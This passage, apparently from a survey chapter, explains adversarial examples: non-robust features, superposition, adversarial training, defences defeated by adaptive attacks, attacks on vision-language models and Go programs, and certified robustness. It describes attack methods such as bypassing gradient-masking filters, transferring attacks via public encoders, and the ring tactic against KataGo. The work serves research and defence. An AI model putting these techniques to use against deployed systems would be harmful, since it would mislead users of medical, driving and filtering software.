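Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, and write the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature helps the classifier on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change an input so that the feature misleads the classifier. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

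To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as dogs, trucks and frogs. For each picture they picked a class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "truck". To a person, the new collection looked like unaltered pictures with random labels.

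They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The visible objects were almost unrelated to the new labels, so the network must have learned nearly everything from the small alterations.

In a stricter version, the old class always determined the new one, so that every dog, for example, might be relabelled as a cat. A network that learned from the visible objects would then call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong, but the trained network was still right 43.7 per cent of the time. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random-label version of the experiment on five collections of medical images. Even to a trained radiologist, the altered images would look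 like unaltered ones with wrong labels.

This is the most informative experiment on the subject, but it does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

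*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether non-robust features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. They also help classify unseen pictures, so they are not accidents of a finite training set. But those pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. Some of the features could be traces of how people took or stored the photographs, like the compression settings that Stojnić and colleagues found in vision encoders, and this experiment could not rule this out.

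### Accuracy at the expense of robustness

If non-robust features are useful, giving them up may reduce accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss is sometimes unavoidable. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1, one strong feature equals y in 95 per cent of cases, and each of d weak features is y·η plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

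With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06, a small fraction of its normal variation, can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, making the same classifier wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

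No cleverer classifier escapes this. After the attack, a case with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary case of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such ordinary cases make up 5 per cent of the total. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can misjudge at most a fifth of them, so it gets at most a fifth of their attacked lookalikes right. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the ordinary error rate is δ,

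accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

More data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack.

The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not whether they do for photographs or X-rays. No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on the theorem's artificial task, whereas people seem to come close to being both on everyday pictures. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one. A developer could insist on robustness in that task without losing accuracy.

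### Features that share internal directions

Another explanation concerns how a network represents features internally. A network often has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the overlaps do little harm. But suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.1. An attacker who raises each feature by 0.1 raises the reading for "dog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The small changes add up just as they did in the pixel example.

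In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Changes to the data that increased superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. A tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features worked better on versions trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those versions had less superposition.

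Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a toy network from the overlaps between its features. A standard search found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated one. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks carried over to a second network 5 per cent of the time when the inputs were unrelated, and 98 per cent of the time when strong correlations between inputs forced both networks to arrange their features in the same way.

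The account explained attacks less well in image classifiers that had enough dimensions to avoid overlaps. When Stevinson and colleagues reduced a ten-class network's last internal layer to two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Overlap in earlier layers or something else might explain those attacks, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples.

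Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations of adversarial fragility. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that networks trained on adversarial examples drop non-robust features because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere heavily with other features. Dropping them leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". Most looked like noise. They varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 20 or fewer. Because the region containing these images extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any picture, and a small change to the picture is enough to move it into the region.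 Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions. This describes the fragility well and gives researchers something to measure, but it does not explain why training produces such regions.

### How fragile features differ from spurious ones

Models learn both non-robust and spurious features because training uses whatever predicts the label. Some researchers therefore describe non-robust features as spurious shortcuts. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds that non-robust features can also mislead models when nobody has attacked, since robust models do better than standard ones on some unaltered test images.

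But a feature can have either fault without the other. An X-ray model might use any of these:

| Feature | Still predicts illness at another hospital? | Survives a tiny deliberate change? |
|---|---|---|
| Large shadow on the lung | Yes | Yes |
| Printed mark from a portable scanner | No | Yes |
| Faint texture caused by the disease | Yes | No |
| Faint noise from one scanner | No | No |

The printed mark is spurious, but too conspicuous for an attacker to erase with changes of 8/255. The faint texture is a real effect of the disease that would help doctors everywhere if they could see it, and it fails only when somebody interferes with the image. Testing at a second hospital would therefore expose only the model's reliance on the mark, and an attack of this size is needed to expose the texture's weakness. Whether the texture counts as spurious depends on the definition, because it generalises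 to new data but is not what a human would use.

Non-robust features also make models more opaque. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on them, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A faithful explanation would have to mention the texture, which a radiologist could not check by looking.

### Whether people share the weakness

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool a group of networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories. People chose wrongly more often than when the researchers added the same alteration upside down, so the content of the alteration mattered, not only its size.

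Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

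These effects are slight biases, but the same kind of alteration can make a network wrong nearly every time. Still, the effects suggest that adversarial changes contain some information that human vision can use. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) supports this, as it averaged the alterations computed for several networks and found recognisable shapes, such as a frog. The noise that usually hides these shapes may therefore be partly specific to each network.

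People and networks still differ a good deal. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons generally found systematic differences between them, with and without time limits. Making a network robust does not necessarily remove these differences, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

The comparison is also unfair to the networks because the experiments on people used alterations designed for machines. An attacker can compute a network's gradient exactly, but nobody can do this for a person. Human vision may have weaknesses that a direct search would find. This hardly matters for most present purposes, because an attacker who wants to deceive a hospital's software can search the software for weaknesses, but not the radiologist's vision.

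## Defences and mathematical certificates against small input changes

In adversarial training, a developer searches a model for weaknesses as an attacker would, then trains the model on what the search finds. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still count it among the most effective defences on standard benchmarks.

### Training against an attacker

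Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead look for

θ̂ = argmin_θ average over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is the loss, δ is a change to the input x, and ε is the most that any single value may change. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the allowed change that does the most damage to this example. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to find parameters that keep the loss low even then. In practice the developer attacks a batch of pictures, adjusts the parameters to do better on the altered versions, and attacks the next batch using the adjusted model. Group-robust training has the same form, with the worst group in place of the worst change.

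For a linear classifier, the gradient-sign step finds the inner maximum exactly, and it lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With changes of 8/255, the reduction was 1.93 for the dog classifier and its 3,072 faint weights, but it would be only about 0.31 for a classifier with 20 weights of ±0.5. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong features over thousands of faint ones, if the strong ones predict the label well enough.

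Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack that takes many small steps. If the attack misses the worst change, a low loss doesn't show that the network can withstand that change. Mądry and colleagues checked for this problem by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were all close together, which suggests that attacks of this kind are unlikely to find much higher losses, though an isolated weak spot could still exist.

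Their best network for handwritten digits classified 89 per cent of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46 per cent under the strongest attack and 64 per cent when the attacker had no access to the network and had to plan the attack on a substitute.

### Defences that failed against new attacks

These figures are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which supposedly resisted an attacker who knew the whole model. Seven of them relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, which made adversarial examples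 harder to find but did not remove them. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One common design put a filter g in front of a classifier f to clean each picture. If the filter rounds pixel values, for example, its output stays constant under most tiny changes, so the gradient of f(g(x)) gives an attacker no useful direction. But the filtered picture has to resemble the original for the classifier to recognise it. The attacker can therefore run the picture through the filter, compute the gradient of f at the result, and use that gradient to change the original picture. Other defences transformed each picture at random, so that the gradient changed from one run to the next. Attackers overcame this by averaging the gradient over many runs.

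When used on their own against such attacks, four of the seven defences that obfuscated the gradient had an accuracy of zero, two had accuracies of 5 and 9 per cent, and one had 55 per cent. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, held up, with an accuracy of 47 per cent.

A single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but a failed attack shows only that this particular search failed. Some failures point to a fault in the attack itself. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can turn a cat into a dog, so an attack that still fails with no limit is not working properly. Similarly, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack must be poor, because its user could have ignored the extra information and run the black-box attack instead.

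Many researchers then began to test their defences against attacks designed for them. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, although the inventors had tried to test them in this way. Huang and colleagues give a recent example of a classifier that relied on random noise and lost much of its apparent robustness once the attack averaged over the noise.

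### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard to make the figures comparable. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and invite outsiders to try attacks fitted to a particular model. They exclude defences that use randomness when classifying, because these have often failed later. The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, where an ordinary network usually scores close to zero. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) lists the leaders in June 2021. The two later records come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*.

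| Date | Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87 | 46 |
| June 2021 | Leader on RobustBench | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6 | 75.3 |

The 2017 figure comes from a different attack, so it is only roughly comparable. The last entry still led in the data that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed in July 2026. Its gain of a point and a half over the previous record came from an operation that replaces small variations in the network's internal values with their average. This operation also makes the gradient zero over part of the range, as some of the broken defences did, so the gain deserves some caution.

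In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5 per cent of unaltered pictures, while the most robust model misclassifies 6.4 per cent, about thirteen times as many. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ImageNet record is 62.1 per cent, for changes half as large.

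Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and extrapolated the trend. They estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited computing power. Reaching that level with existing methods would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

Some of the shortfall comes from flaws in the benchmark. AutoAttack fooled their best model on 2,629 of 10,000 pictures, and GPT-4 and three members of the team then tried to classify the altered versions. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some plainly showed something else, so a perfect score on this benchmark would require wrong answers about some pictures. Without those 727, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. The team members would have scored about 90 per cent on the whole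 set, assuming they made no mistakes on the pictures that the model got right. The attack was aimed at the network, so this isn't quite a measure of human accuracy under attack.

A robust model can also differ greatly from people on pictures that are not small alterations of other pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested four robust ImageNet models, using an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, such as a lion for one and a race car for the other. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model matched about half of their choices on the pictures designed to divide it from another model, while the majority view of other people matched 85 to 87 per cent. The models had to average one half, because whenever people side with one model they contradict the other. That did not require all four to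 do equally badly, or the search to find so many pictures that people sort consistently and a robust model gets confidently wrong. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time.

### Vision-language models

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this makes it impractical to train a large vision-language model that way from scratch. Researchers instead fine-tune only the vision encoder and put it back into the larger model.

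Open models without such a defence do badly. The measurements below include the attack on Qwen3-VL by Zhang and colleagues, who also tried it on video. The others come from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) and *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The last row concerns CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions and supplies the vision encoder for many larger systems.

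| Model | Largest change per value | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, pictures | 4/255 | Whole model | Object replaced in 38.2% of cases |
| Qwen3-VL, video | 1/255 | Whole model | Object replaced in 35.9% of cases |
| Four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters | About 13/255 | Vision encoder | Description no longer fits in 93.0 to 99.8% of cases; fits the attacker's chosen picture in 2.0 to 41.2% |
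| CLIP, no defence | 4/255 | Whole model | 0% classified correctly |

Spoiling a description is clearly much easier than dictating a new one. One of the four open models, Phi-3.5-Vision, gave the attacker's description in only about 2 per cent of cases, and larger changes didn't raise the figure. It may be harder to steer than the others, or this attack may be poorly suited to it. Experiments on Qwen3-VL give reason to take the second possibility seriously, because two of the attacks tried on that model would, on their own, have made it look far more robust than it is. One, an older type that Zhang and colleagues adapted for comparison, never succeeded, even with changes of 16/255. The other levelled off at a success rate of about 24 per cent.

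Accuracy on unaltered pictures is a poor guide to robustness here too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two models to which they had full access. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the changes were large.

Defences help, but they somewhat reduce ordinary accuracy. Nie and colleagues moved parts of an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP into the original model, beginning with the layer that receives the picture. On a collection of everyday objects, with changes of 4/255, this layer alone raised robust accuracy from 0 to 55.0 per cent, and adding the next component raised it to 80.7 per cent. The transplanted layer mostly suppresses fine detail, where small alterations have their effect. Changes to the deeper layers added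 little robustness and tended to reduce accuracy on new kinds of picture. The defence that Nie and colleagues propose alters only the early layers. Across 16 collections, it was on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the standard fine-tuned model on ordinary pictures and 4.4 points more accurate under attack.

All these attackers could read at least part of the model. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, held in spring 2026, that came closer to realistic conditions. Fifty-four teams altered pictures from car cameras to make driving models answer questions wrongly. The organisers compressed the pictures before testing them, and in the second round they used one model known to the teams and one hidden from them. The scores combine damage with a penalty for visible changes, so they aren't error rates.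 The winning team added blur and stray characters to the pictures. An attacker can use text in a picture to mislead a driving model without knowing its parameters, and a defence against changes of 4/255 doesn't address this.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

The board game Go offers a good test of whether these weaknesses disappear as systems become more capable. Go programs have long been much stronger than any human player, and they learn by playing against copies of themselves, so every training game has an opponent trying to win.

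In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its parameters. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs easily beat the attacking program. Its main method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same method worked on other strong programs that the attacker had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and beat KataGo without computer help during the games.

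KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, but a retrained attacker could still beat it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-made positions with rings, many rounds of training against successive new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

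A program's strength is usually measured by its results against opponents who are trying to play well, and such opponents rarely create these rings. That is a sound measure of ordinary play, but an attacker only has to steer the game towards positions where the program is weak. So a program with an excellent average result can have a weakness that the average doesn't reveal and that an opponent can exploit in almost every game. The follow-up study adds that retrained programs didn't learn the general idea from examples and kept losing to new versions of the attack. A person who has understood the danger to one ring is not much surprised by others. Go is also easier to defend than most settings, because the rules are fixed and practice games are unlimited. These results don't prove that every capable system has such a weakness, but they do mean that robustness shouldn't be inferred from strength.

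### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that, for one input x, the model gives the same output under every change within a limit ε. It replaces the search for an attack and covers changes that nobody has thought of.

A tiny network, for example, has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker can move each up or down by up to 0.1. It has two internal units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and approves a payment if the score s = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ is above zero. Before any attack, the score is 0.3.

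Exact verification examines every combination of active and inactive units. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1. Exchanging the inputs gives the same bound when x₂ is larger, so no allowed change can block the payment.

The number of combinations can double with every unit, so the bank's small 400-unit credit network could have up to 2⁴⁰⁰. In practice, many units stay active or inactive throughout the allowed range, and good software skips the combinations that can't occur. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 300-unit networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*,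 Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked every test picture given to one digit classifier, allowing changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range. They found an adversarial example for 4.38 per cent of the pictures and proved that none existed for the rest.

Bound propagation is faster because it passes only ranges through the network. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2, and the score lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The method fails to certify this safe payment because it doesn't use the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. If the attacker may move the inputs by only 0.05, the same method gives a lowest score of 0.1 and succeeds. It may fail to certify a safe decision, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, and for a large network the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. Developers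 can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, but this usually makes it less accurate.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a method that doesn't require examining the network's internals. They make many copies of the picture, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify each copy and report the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

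Suppose that the network answers "dog" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, and some copies move out of the region that the network calls "dog". The proof asks which shape of region would make this easiest for the attacker. The answer is a region with a flat boundary, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the picture, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The attacker has to move the picture all the way to that boundary before half of the copies fall outside. For any other shape with the same p, the attacker has to move it at least as far. In simplified form, the answer is therefore certain to stay the same for every change shorter than

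R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Nobody can examine every possible noisy copy, so p is a cautious estimate from a large sample. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong.

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every one of them by 8/255 gives a length of

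√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

which is more than ten times the certified radius. Spread evenly over the picture, a length of 1.16 would let each value move by only about three quarters of a single step on the scale from 0 to 255. Increasing the noise doesn't solve the problem. With p still at 0.99, a radius of 12.2 would require a σ of about 5.2, so the noise would be several times the whole range from black to white and nothing of the picture would be visible.

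The method works for networks of any size and needs only black-box access. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of pictures against changes shorter than 0.5, but each certificate took about 100,000 runs of the network. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences still tend either to be slow in use or to do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained models. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a defence with a modest guarantee and one that resists attacks better but has no proof.

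### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the kind of change it specifies. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can alter thousands of pixel values by large amounts, so a proof about small changes in brightness generally doesn't cover it. Such a proof also doesn't cover a rotated scan, a sticker on a road sign or stray text in a camera picture. Researchers have developed certificates for some of these changes, but each needs its own proof, and nobody can list every change an attacker might make. These certificates don't apply to the ring trick in Go, which consists of legal moves rather than small changes to an input.

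A certificate also does not show that the original output is correct. If a model calls a malignant mole benign, a proof may show that no small change will alter that wrong answer. Diagnoses based on the two-hospital scanner rule could easily be certified, because small changes to pixel values would not hide the portable scanner's printed mark. Reports of certified accuracy therefore count only pictures that have a certificate and are classified correctly, which requires labelled test cases.

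A larger certified radius is not always better. The 727 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues set aside had changed by no more than 8/255. A model certified at that radius on the originals would have to keep the original label on every altered version, including those that now show a different animal.

### Who gains from an attack

Robust models are less accurate on unaltered inputs, so whether one is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an ordinary model is right about 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures and always wrong under attack, while a robust one matches the record figures of 93.6 per cent on unaltered pictures and 75.3 per cent under attack. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model does better only when more than about 7 per cent of inputs come from attackers. If a mistake caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an accidental one, the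 threshold falls to about 0.8 per cent. The share of inputs that come from attackers may well exceed both thresholds for a spam filter or a system that screens uploaded pictures, but probably doesn't for a model that reads X-rays straight from the hospital's own scanner.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few real attackers need their changes to be imperceptible. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it down, and someone who wants a forbidden picture to pass a filter can keep trying different pictures until the filter makes an ordinary mistake. With error rates like those above, this would take about 200 attempts on average against the ordinary model and about 16 against the robust one, so a defence against subtle attacks can make a crude one easier. Subtle changes may not be the safest option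 for the attacker either. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple software detects almost all of AutoAttack's changes at 8/255. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too, and one of the methods that failed in 2018 was a detector.

In medicine, large payments depend on diagnoses, as Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, so others may have a reason to falsify a scan even though the patient has none. Doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes partly according to what insurers will pay for. If an insurer uses a model to decide whether to pay for an operation, a clinic that profits from operations has a motive to influence the model. It could submit another patient's scan, which needs no technical skill, but that is plainly fraud, and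 an investigator who compares the scan with the patient may discover it. Finlayson and colleagues stress that some manipulations involve no obvious misrepresentation. A clinic might rotate a photograph of a mole, or describe the same condition in different words, and could defend either as an ordinary choice.

The risk of an attack depends on access as well as motive. Vandenburgh notes that a hospital can control who handles its image files. This holds for a model that the hospital runs on its own scans, but an insurer receives its files from people who stand to gain from altering them. Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection if it was built on a public vision encoder, because an attacker can use the public encoder to prepare altered images, as Zini and colleagues observe. An auditor would therefore have good reason to test the insurer's system against altered scans, while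 for the same model inside the hospital, it might be more useful to check what happens when the scanner changes.

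## What testing, error bounds and output checking can guarantee

A hospital that tests an X-ray model on images from its new scanner learns how often the model is right, but not why. Medicine has long relied on evidence of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. But plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors badly. Surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but more of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group.

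Good trial results can therefore be a better reason to rely on a model than a good explanation of it. But they support only the decision the trial tested. The pneumonia models that rated patients with asthma as low-risk correctly predicted who dies under normal hospital care. A hospital could use them to find patients who need more than normal care, but not to decide whom to send home, because sending patients home changes their care.

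### Reliability without understanding

Computational reliabilism turns this practice into a theory. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), compare a computer simulation with an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will normally make another tomorrow, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works.

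Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Reliability is a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is evidence of reliability but not the same thing. Durán groups the other evidence into three kinds: technical performance, such as validation and error handling; scientific practice, such as the use of sound concepts and expert knowledge; and acceptance by research communities that have debated and replicated the results.

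One of Durán's examples is a network that Wu and Zhang trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs. Durán still considers its outputs unjustified, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and facial features alone give no grounds for calling anyone a criminal. This is a good reason for suspicion, but better testing might also have exposed the problem, since Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more diverse set of faces.

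The theory sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. Durán accepts that indicators can conflict and leaves their relative weight open. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving a user "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can override.

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that understanding how it works is neither. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen asks users to first write a "contract" that specifies the cases the model will handle, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. He grants that understanding a model can reduce the test data needed and helps when the contract is vague.

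### Reliable on which cases?

On the reliabilist view, as Vandenburgh describes it, the chance that a belief based on a model is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations, and someone has to decide which set is relevant. Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of a hospital's 1,000 patients: 99 per cent of the 900 with X-rays from a fixed scanner and 59 per cent of the 100 with X-rays from a portable one. A doctor looking at a portable X-ray should use the 59 per cent figure. But if the patient is also a woman over eighty who smokes, the model's accuracy may differ for each of these groups and for every combination of them. A narrower group fits the patient better but contains fewer test cases to estimate accuracy from.

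To choose a sensible group, the doctor has to know that the type of scanner affects the model's answers and that, say, the day of the week does not. Opacity hides this information. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal to measure reliability only over cases similar to the one at hand, but then somebody has to choose a measure of similarity. Adversarial examples show that counting changes to pixels is a poor choice. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adds that shortcuts are hard to anticipate because people often can't express in meaningful concepts what a model uses. He notes that scientists still control other parts of the process.

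Shen could reply that black-box experiments, such as altering the scanner's mark on an X-ray, also show what a model responds to, at least for features that somebody suspects. This seems right, so the critics have shown only that users need some knowledge of what a model responds to, not that they need to know its mechanism.

A system's record in one place can also be a poor guide to how it will perform in another. Durán (2025), in the preprint of *Beyond transparency*, accepts that some systems are reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that the company exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment.

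Humphreys also objects that a rare but serious error can be a reason to stop calling a program reliable, even if it hardly changes the program's success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of a face-recognition program that has an excellent record and then places an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that users can suspend or revise their judgment on that basis.

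His example of the Ariane 5 rocket also bears on the choice of cases. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software stored a velocity in a format too small for it. The software had worked on every flight of the earlier Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently. An engineer could have seen from how the program stored velocities, but not from its success rate alone, that the old flights were not a fair test.

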